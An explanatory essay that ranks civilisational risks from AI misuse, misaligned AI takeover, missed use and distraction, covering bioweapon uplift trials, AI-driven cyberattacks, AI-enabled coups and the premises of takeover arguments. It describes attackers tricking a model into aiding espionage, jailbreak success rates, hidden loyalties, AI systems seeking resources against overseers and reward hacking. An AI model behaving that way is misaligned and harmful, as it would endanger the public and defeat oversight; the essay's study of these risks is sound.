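# The greatest risk to civilisation in the 2020s: AI misuse, AI takeover, failure to use AI, or distraction from other dangers

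## The four answers and how risks are ranked

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could do serious harm to human civilisation across the whole world. When the US Congress ordered an assessment of them in 2022, it listed examples in the act, which now stands in the U.S. Code: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt changes of climate, and threats, intentional or accidental, from emerging technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI) belongs in that last group, and it makes the list harder to put in order, because different people see it as a weapon, an adversary, a neglected tool or a false alarm. Hence four answers to the question of what most endangers civilisation in the 2020s:

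1. People will misuse AI. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do large-scale harm or to seize power, for instance by building a biological weapon with its help.
2. AI will take over. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse, suddenly or by degrees.
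3. People will fail to use AI. Missed use is harm that AI could have prevented but did not, because someone delayed it, banned it, ignored it or could not afford it.
4. People will worry about AI and neglect something worse. The distraction claim is the claim that concern about AI catastrophe takes attention or resources from problems that deserve them more, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or the harms AI already does.

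Only misuse and takeover are hazards, meaning events or processes that would themselves do the damage. Missed use is an omission, as when a disease kills people and someone who had a tool against it didn't use it. Distraction is a misallocation of attention, which is a further step removed from any death. If attention to rogue machines leads to deaths at all, they occur in an epidemic or a war that officials would have prevented had they been thinking about it.

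Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, recommend that people who study human extinction adopt the vocabulary of disaster research, and split a risk into hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response. In a flood, the hazard is the rising river, the exposure is the number of houses on the plain, the vulnerability is how badly those houses are built, and the response is what people do about it. Missed use and distraction are both failures of response. Cremer and Kemp complain that writers on existential risk mostly compare hazards and leave out the other three parts. That is a fair reason to keep all four answers in the comparison even though they differ in kind, but it doesn't justify adding them up as if they were four separate death tolls.

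Misuse differs from takeover in that a human intends the harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, similarly separate accidents and misuse from AI systems with goals opposed to human interests. They add that scenarios about misaligned goals typically assume a more capable AI, one that performs at least as well as humans across a wide range of tasks. A person intent on murder could use a less capable one. The case for ranking misuse first rests on this difference. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with an AI's help is far more likely to do at a much earlier stage.

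Some cases involve both misuse and takeover. A general who has an AI seize a government for him has misused the AI, but if it then permanently stops taking his orders, the coup has become a takeover.

### Catastrophe, extinction and the word "existential"

Here, a global catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, unless a source defines it otherwise. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means more than 820 million deaths. Cremer and Kemp note that published definitions vary but tend to be based on a loss of life of about this size. Congress gave no number and referred to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Such events are harder to forecast because honest observers could disagree about whether one had happened.

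The meaning of "existential" is harder to settle. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the academic use of the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 applied it to outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later wrote of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions include extinction, collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia. Congress limited "existential risk" to human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues propose the same limit for the debate about AI, where they find writers on both sides using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably.

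The choice of definition affects the ranking. A takeover that left everyone fed and alive but permanently without a say would be among the worst possible outcomes on Ord's definition, but would not count at all on the narrow one. Cremer and Kemp report that journalists have repeatedly and mistakenly presented Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

In a later paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would include a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. By that standard, a world that gave up AI for ever, and stopped advancing as a result, could have suffered an existential catastrophe solely by failing to use AI, though few people outside the field would call it that.

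Existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Technological stagnation alone does not count. Where a source means extinction alone, later sections use the word "extinction".

A risk factor causes no catastrophe by itself but makes other catastrophes more likely or worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the usual example of a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but might push the countries involved towards weapons that could. They argue that AI already in use may also be a risk factor, by shifting power between states, companies and citizens or by corrupting information. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do a task. If novices completed a laboratory procedure 5% of the time unaided and 15% of the time with a chatbot (invented figures), the uplift would be ten percentage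 points. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked superforecasters about the year 2100, although the institute described their record in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* as being "over short time horizons". In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. So when the two groups disagree, the label "superforecaster" alone does not settle whom to believe.

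### The years to 2029 and the years to 2036

From October 2026, a little over three years of the decade remain, and some dangers that look large over ten years look small over so short a period. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts ranked global risks by severity, once for the period to 2028 and once for the period to 2036. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th on the two-year list and 5th on the ten-year list, the largest climb of any risk. Extreme weather rose from 4th to 1st. The survey records perceptions, and its AI category includes effects on jobs and society as well as catastrophic outcomes, so it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. But it does show that people who agree about every danger can still rank them differently if they are considering different periods.

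The reason is arithmetical. If a danger stays constant from year to year and has a 2% chance of striking in ten years, its chance of striking in the three and a quarter years to the end of 2029 is about 0.65%. But if a danger grows as a technology improves, most of its ten-year risk comes in the later years, outside the shorter window.

"Risk in the 2020s" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the harm occurs before 2030, or that people make the decisive choices before 2030 and the harm comes later, as it would if companies built a system in 2028 and lost control of it in 2033. The later sections use the period to the end of 2029 to judge which danger is greatest this decade, and the ten years to 2036 for harm that would follow from this decade's choices. They also include forecasts to 2100 because there are many of them, but an estimate for 2100 cannot be used as one for 2029.

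### Probability, expected loss and the value of effort

Even after the terms and the time period are defined, there are at least three sensible ways to rank dangers. One can rank them by how likely they are, by expected loss (the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens), or by how much good one more unit of effort would do, where a unit could be a million dollars, a year of a researcher's time or an afternoon of a minister's time.

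The three orders can contradict one another. Here are two invented hazards, with figures that describe no real danger:

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 2% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 8.2 billion (everyone) |
| Expected loss | 2 million lives | 8.2 million lives |
| Share of the risk that a given sum removes | a tenth | a hundredth |
| Expected lives the sum saves | 200,000 | 82,000 |

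A is twenty times as likely as B, but B's expected loss is roughly four times as large because it would kill everybody. A still ranks first as a target for spending, since the same money would achieve more against it. Someone can therefore consistently say both that B is the greatest risk and that we should spend the next sum on A.

Hazard A's expected loss of 2 million deaths is an average weighted by the odds, not a forecast, since either nobody dies or 100 million people do. A very unlikely event can therefore rank first. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the standard point that preventing extinction can be extremely valuable even if extinction is improbable, because a large enough loss outweighs a small probability.

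The method's weakness is that it needs the small probability to be roughly right. Hazard B leads on expected loss only while its chance stays above about one in 4,100. If the chance is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, A leads on every measure. For an event that has never happened, no forecaster has a track record that would justify choosing one of those numbers over the other. Cremer and Kemp argue that expected value works worst where probabilities are low and poorly known, which is where writers on existential risk use it most, and that a figure lends scientific authority to what may be a guess. They are right about the false precision, but anyone who divides a budget between dangers is still weighing likelihood against severity, and leaving out the numbers only hides the guesses.

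Ranking by effort also requires an estimate of the share of the risk that the money would remove, which is often the number people know least about. In the example, the money would have to remove about a fortieth of B's risk, instead of a hundredth, to do as much good as it would if spent on A.

Hazard A would also cause far fewer than 820 million deaths, the threshold for a global catastrophe. Anyone who ranks only global catastrophes would leave it out, even though reducing it is the better use of the money.

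### What distraction and missed use can cost

Suppose that alarm about B leads governments to neglect A, and that A's chance rises from 2% to 2.5%. Because A would kill 100 million people, the neglect adds 500,000 expected deaths, bringing A's total to 2.5 million. Distraction can account for some or all of that total but never more. The 2.5 million already includes the 500,000, so a table that gave A one row and distraction another would count the same deaths twice.

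The attention presumably reduced B's risk somewhat. If it cut that risk by 1%, it saved 82,000 expected lives, and the shift lost 418,000 on balance. If it had cut B's risk by more than about 6%, the shift would have been worth making and would not have been a distraction. The distraction claim therefore requires that alarm about AI caused the neglect, that the neglected danger got worse as a result, and that the attention reduced the risk from AI by less than the neglect raised the other risk.

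Missed use works the same way. If an AI system could have cut A's chance from 2% to 1.5% and nobody used it, the omission accounts for 500,000 expected deaths, which A's total already includes. Missed use can also cause deaths without a global catastrophe. Ordinary diseases are nearly certain to kill people every year, and more people die when a cure arrives late, but that loss can't exceed the toll of the disease itself. So neither missed use nor distraction can do more harm than the dangers people leave unaddressed, and anyone who ranks either one first has to show that those dangers are large.

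### Whether to count people who do not yet exist

The example so far counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later, and some philosophers think this is most of what makes it bad. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate of 10 quadrillion future people if humanity never leaves Earth. If those people are counted, the money that removed a hundredth of hazard B's risk saves about 100 billion expected lives instead of 82,000. That is half a million times as many as the same money saves against hazard A.

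B overtakes A on the value of effort long before the numbers become so strange. It does so once extinction counts as a loss of more than 20 billion lives, which is the 8.2 billion people now living plus about 12 billion more. Someone who cares about the next few generations but gives no weight to the far future could therefore already prefer to spend on B.

Others reject the step altogether. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, and that preventing people from coming into existence wrongs nobody. On that view, 10 quadrillion people who would never exist add nothing to the total. The arithmetic raises a separate problem. If the stakes are big enough, any far-fetched danger with a probability above zero outranks every ordinary one. By the same reasoning, you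 should hand your wallet to a stranger who promises enough future happiness in return. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and Cremer and Kemp know of no consistent practical answer to it.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without settling how much future generations count. They consider the argument from future generations a poor guide for a democracy because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by living people. The later sections therefore rank risks first by the harm to the living, and mention future generations where counting them would change the ranking. Counting them changes it most for AI takeover and the worst engineered pandemics, where the concern includes extinction or permanent loss of control,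 and least for failure to use AI, where the victims are mostly people alive now.

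## The case for putting misuse of AI first

People who rank misuse first argue that it requires less than a takeover does. A takeover requires a misaligned AI that can overcome human resistance, while misuse requires only one person who wants to do harm and a system good enough to help. Such systems can already be bought. So someone can rank misuse first without any opinion on whether machines will ever surpass humans or want anything.

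Many people want to do harm, at least of the ordinary criminal kind. Researchers at the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report. The number of active gangs rose from 33 to 114. Fewer people want to commit mass murder, but some do. In India in 2025, police investigated a doctor and several others over an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, and suspected them of using chatbots for their research. Nobody knows whether the chatbots' answers helped, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report in the Guardian.

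The risk from any one kind of attack is roughly the number of people who try it multiplied by each person's chance of success, and AI could raise both. Suppose, using invented figures, that twenty people a year try to start a pandemic and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly risk is then about 0.2%. If AI doubles the number of people who try and makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to about 0.56%. Experiments can measure how much AI improves a person's chance of success. But the risk depends just as much on how many people would try without AI and how likely they would be to succeed, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

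One difficulty for this argument is that few people want to cause a catastrophe. Extortionists want money, so they need their victims alive to pay. Government weapons scientists have the skill to kill on a vast scale but seldom have a reason to release something that would spread back to their own country. The few people who might welcome a catastrophe have mostly lacked the means. Misuse becomes a danger to civilisation if AI gives those few the means, or if it lets someone with an ordinary ambition, such as ruling a country, do something irreversible.

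### Biological and chemical weapons

Most of the argument that misuse of AI threatens civilisation concerns biology, because an infectious disease multiplies on its own, while a chemical weapon's toll depends on how much of it someone can make and spread. A chemical attack could be dreadful and still kill far fewer than 820 million people.

Anyone who wanted to start an epidemic would have to plan the work, obtain materials, carry out laboratory procedures, notice and fix mistakes, produce enough of the agent and release it, all without getting caught. A chatbot can help with planning and troubleshooting, but it can't do the physical work. People disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in the parts a chatbot can help with.

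Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on this. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried, without instruction, to complete tasks that model the steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the web and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the web. Success required growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

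The trial showed no apparent uplift, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The people with chatbots did do better in smaller ways. More of them grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group succeeded. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the chatbots may have had no effect, or even reduced success, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely.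 Hong and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact because the main comparison had few successes, so it deserves less weight. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot.

One explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and can hardly write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) propose another in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which is that the chatbots gave bad advice. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. They found that only 29 people in the chatbot group used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, which made the low completion rate look like a lack of hands-on skill,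 but many of the 56 had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better.

This makes it reasonable to expect more uplift from a repeat of the trial, though nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. The 41% is an upper limit, because people who picked the right materials may have been more careful workers in general, so giving everyone the right answer might not get 41% of them through.

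#### What Anthropic's thresholds add

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more worried about its own products than the trial alone would justify. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable, has one threshold for chemical and biological weapons that somebody has already developed (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it.

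*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The older wording described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold, so the company's reports that its models have not reached CB-2 would be less reassuring than under the older wording.

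In its 2026 system cards (the documents on testing and risks that accompany a new model), Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it applied the same protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Mythos 5 was the hardest case. In the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic reached its verdict, notes that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

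The trial and the system cards can both be right. Hong and colleagues tested models that were about a year older, and measured whether novices could finish a harmless procedure in a stocked laboratory. Anthropic has to judge whether a model could help someone get all the way to a weapon, which no one can test directly. When it "treats" a model as CB-1, it applies safeguards in case the model has that ability. It doesn't claim to have seen a chemistry graduate succeed. Anthropic wrote that its less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it was uncertain how limited. The trial can't show that a 2026 model is safe either. No one has yet measured how much current models help the people Anthropic has in mind, so the evidence fits both a modest uplift and a large one.

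#### Materials, hands and motives

Critics of the biological argument mostly point to the difficulty of the physical work. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, says that having the recipe doesn't mean being able to do the work. The work takes skill, as well as equipment and materials costing tens of thousands of dollars, according to Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低*, which cites Australia's public broadcaster. The same report also includes the opposing concern that companies can hardly restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private.

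In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) answer that critics lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They put learning to carry out the steps of a procedure in order and spot common failures at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure at years. They believe the simplest route to biological harm needs only the easy skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

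The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without a chatbot learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Yet about nineteen in twenty participants failed to complete the sequence in eight weeks, even with unlimited attempts and a laboratory that someone else had equipped. A determined attacker could take longer, but would also have to find the equipment and materials, which Hong and colleagues did not test. Jia and colleagues have a good case that inexperience is a weak defence, but that doesn't show the other obstacles are weak too.

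A known biological agent could kill a great many people without causing a global catastrophe, especially where vaccines or treatments already exist. The worst outcomes probably require a new agent that spreads well, and the likely attacker would then be an expert rather than a novice. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, expects the more immediate risk to come from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff, because AI amplifies their expertise. Known cases of misuse fit her view. Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of researchers outside the United States who had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. In one, they planned experiments on adapting a highly pathogenic bird flu virus to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics,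 and the cases don't prove that the researchers intended harm or succeeded, but they did have training and facilities.

AI is also getting better at designing living things. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used generative AI to write complete genomes, sixteen of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, and designing one that would infect people and spread is much harder. That kind of ability would eventually matter for CB-2.

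Governments can strengthen the physical obstacles. In November 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to the journal Science as listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such measures work against attackers regardless of which model they have downloaded. They also affect the ranking by value of effort, because money can reduce a danger that passes through a few checkpoints.

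The case for putting biological misuse first rests on a small and unmeasured probability of an enormous loss. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project on its own. It predicts that the danger will come from AI reducing the obstacles that have kept people with bad intentions from acting on them. If those obstacles are already shrinking, there is reason to act before there is proof, because the proof would be an attack.

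### Cyberattack

Spies and criminals already use AI to break into computers, so the case for this danger doesn't have to rest on tests with harmless stand-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and later traced to a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that Claude did 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The figures come from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play the episode down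 and perhaps another to make its model sound impressive.

Tests since then show how quickly the underlying ability has grown. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation, focused on the technology that runs industrial machinery, in 3 of 10.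 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI set up these networks without security staff or much of the defensive software that a real company might run, and it didn't penalise models for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once the model had access to the network, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

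OpenAI has since gone further with its own model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all degrees of severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Experts had set Astra to work on a hardened web browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Opening a single file in the browser was enough to let Astra run commands on the underlying computer.

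OpenAI sells the model it assessed here, and the tests took place without most of the restrictions that customers face. The company has limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers, and defenders are due to get access next. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for the previous model. Roughly one attempt in twelve therefore got past the model itself, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch the rest. The "Critical" rating describes what the model could do without protections. It doesn't mean that an attack on critical systems is likely, or that one would bring down a country.

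#### The attacks of November 2026

In late November the Swiss authorities confirmed that attackers had used AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision, in five cyber attacks. Four succeeded, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, among them providers of electricity, water and telecommunications, and two of those succeeded. EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026) adds that none caused significant disruption. In the same month the security company CloudSek reported that hackers it linked to Kazakhstan had used an AI agent to take more than 2,000 documents from state institutions in Tajikistan, according to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, which cites Reuters.

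Florian Schütz, who runs the Swiss cyber security centre, argued against panic on the grounds that an agent still needs a flaw to exploit (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents 'cannot get into a system' without a flaw*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* that the Swiss attackers got in through weak passwords and faults that were already public. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. They also own the system, can read all of its code, and in Astra's case get access to the best tools before the general public does. If AI can help repair every flaw it can find, better models might make networks safer.

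Attackers can exploit a flaw in the time between its discovery and its repair. Switzerland's centre now asks operators to install critical updates within 24 hours, but plenty of organisations take far longer and some never install them. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) reports that a series of attacks on small American water systems in 2026 exploited faults that had been public for years, and that there is no evidence the attackers needed AI. Hurried updates are risky too, and American officials have linked them to recent failures at Microsoft, in air traffic and on an internal network of the National Security Agency, as Adevărul reports. Attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month a year earlier, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*. Defenders may well win in the long run, but attackers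 seem to have the advantage for the rest of this decade.

#### Could it threaten civilisation?

Cyberattacks are likely to do serious damage. But to kill more than a tenth of humanity, an attack would have to deprive a large part of the world of power, clean water or food for months, disrupting supplies faster than engineers could restore them by hand. No attack described so far comes anywhere close. Utilities run different equipment, so a method of breaking into one water company won't necessarily work on another, and switching something off usually shows the owner where to look for the breach.

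That diversity protects people less than it used to. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says that industrial control systems were partly safe because so few people understood them, and that an attacker can now have an AI agent learn how they work. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in about nine out of ten attempts. But the models sometimes skipped essential steps or assumed access they didn't have, and Frenos stresses that they weren't allowed to attack real systems. In January 2026 attackers used Claude against a water utility in Mexico and found the monitoring screens, but failed to reach the controls.

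Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the threat is not as bad as people like to imagine, but worse than most of them realise. He believes defenders could win but expects that they won't. Attacks of this kind will probably kill hospital patients. That would make cyberattack the most probable of the three routes, though also the least likely to kill a tenth of humanity by itself. The larger danger is that it could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by persuading one nuclear power during a crisis that another had begun a war.

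### Seizing power

A coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to drive the tanks and guard the television station, officials have to keep paying the civil servants, and any of them can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters needed elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the troops' commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Even a dictator firmly in power depends on soldiers and officials who could stop obeying.

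Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence in three ways. Military or political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need anyone's consent. The head of an AI company or project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass security tests but later act for someone other than the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep the best systems for themselves and gain an advantage in weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match. Davidson and his colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects, and that established democracies are vulnerable too.

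*How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, covers the forms such a coup might take. One is a familiar military coup with machines in place of soldiers. A private group could also build its own armed forces. In the least dramatic version, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power one at a time, and there might never be a day when anyone could say a coup had happened.

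A ruler who wants the secret police to read everybody's messages needs people to do the reading, and they cost money, miss things and sometimes warn their friends. AI could read all of the messages and pick out the organisers of a protest before it took place. The ruler would then no longer need another group whose reluctance has limited what rulers could do.

Persuasion could help as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though they chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as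 effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity, since coached experts could match it once the researchers held it to human speed and message length. That is some comfort about the danger of a machine with hypnotic powers, but less about governments, which can pay for quantity. However, giving to charity is easy to agree to, and the people in the experiments had sat down to chat, which few voters will do with a party's software. Persuading a soldier to fire on a crowd would be much harder, and nobody has tested anything like it.

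#### Rival institutions

Would-be autocrats would face opponents with AI systems of their own, including courts, legislatures, other branches of the armed forces, competing AI companies and foreign governments. If every side has persuasive chatbots, there is no obvious reason why the plotters' chatbots should win. AI companies have also stayed close to one another in at least one relevant skill. A few weeks after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's network, GPT-5.5 had matched its original success rate.

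Davidson and colleagues reply that the danger lies in one group getting far ahead of the others. Wiblin lists automated AI research and the speed at which systems improve among the conditions that could cause this. If a company's models begin to do its research, a lead of a few months might become enormous before a court could act. Rival institutions also couldn't react to a well-hidden loyalty, because they wouldn't know about it.

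The reply works only if AI becomes much more capable than it is now. *AI-enabled coups* concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and Forethought attributes the threat to AI "more broadly capable than humans". Replacing an army would also require manufacturing a great many robots. The coup argument therefore lacks the main attraction of the case for misuse, which is that misuse could happen with today's systems. It fits the ten years to 2036 better than the three left in this decade, although a leader who only wanted better surveillance could start at once.

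A successful coup would not necessarily kill many people, though it could lead to a global catastrophe through war or famine. By itself, it would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers controlled almost the whole world and nobody could ever remove them. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, the generals fell out or the soldiers deserted. A workforce of machines that obeyed the rulers would make each of these less likely to end the regime. We can only guess how long such a regime would last, but the chance that it could be permanent is the reason to rank a coup using AI above an ordinary one.

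Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of the most capable systems, and government purchasing from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures would be a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But wider sharing also means more people could use powerful models for the other two routes.

Someone who staged a coup with AI might not keep power. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use other people to keep the AI in check as it did so. If the AI had goals of its own, he would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped it.

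## The case for putting takeover by a misaligned AI first

People who rank takeover first think a company could build an AI system that gains control without anyone intending it to, and that people might be unable to take that control back. They rank this danger first mainly because of the size of the loss. If a takeover killed everyone, a 10% chance of one would mean an expected loss of 820 million lives, and a 1% chance would still mean 82 million.

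The argument has five premises:

1. Developers are building AI systems that plan and act over long periods.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Most goals give a system a reason to keep running and to gain resources.
4. A system more capable than its overseers could succeed in this against their wishes.
5. The loss of control might be permanent.

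The conclusion needs all five premises, so a critic has to reject only one. Moderate doubts about several premises also compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, ends up with about a 33% chance that all five hold, while someone who gives each 50% ends up with about 3%. Two people's estimates of the chance of takeover can therefore differ tenfold even if they aren't very far apart on any single premise.

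### The premises and their critics

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, because AI companies advertise it. Customers save little time if they have to approve every step, so developers have a commercial reason to build agents that can work alone for hours or days.

The second premise combines two problems. One is saying what we want. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. The other is getting a system to pursue what we said. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and an automatic process strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a program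 playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

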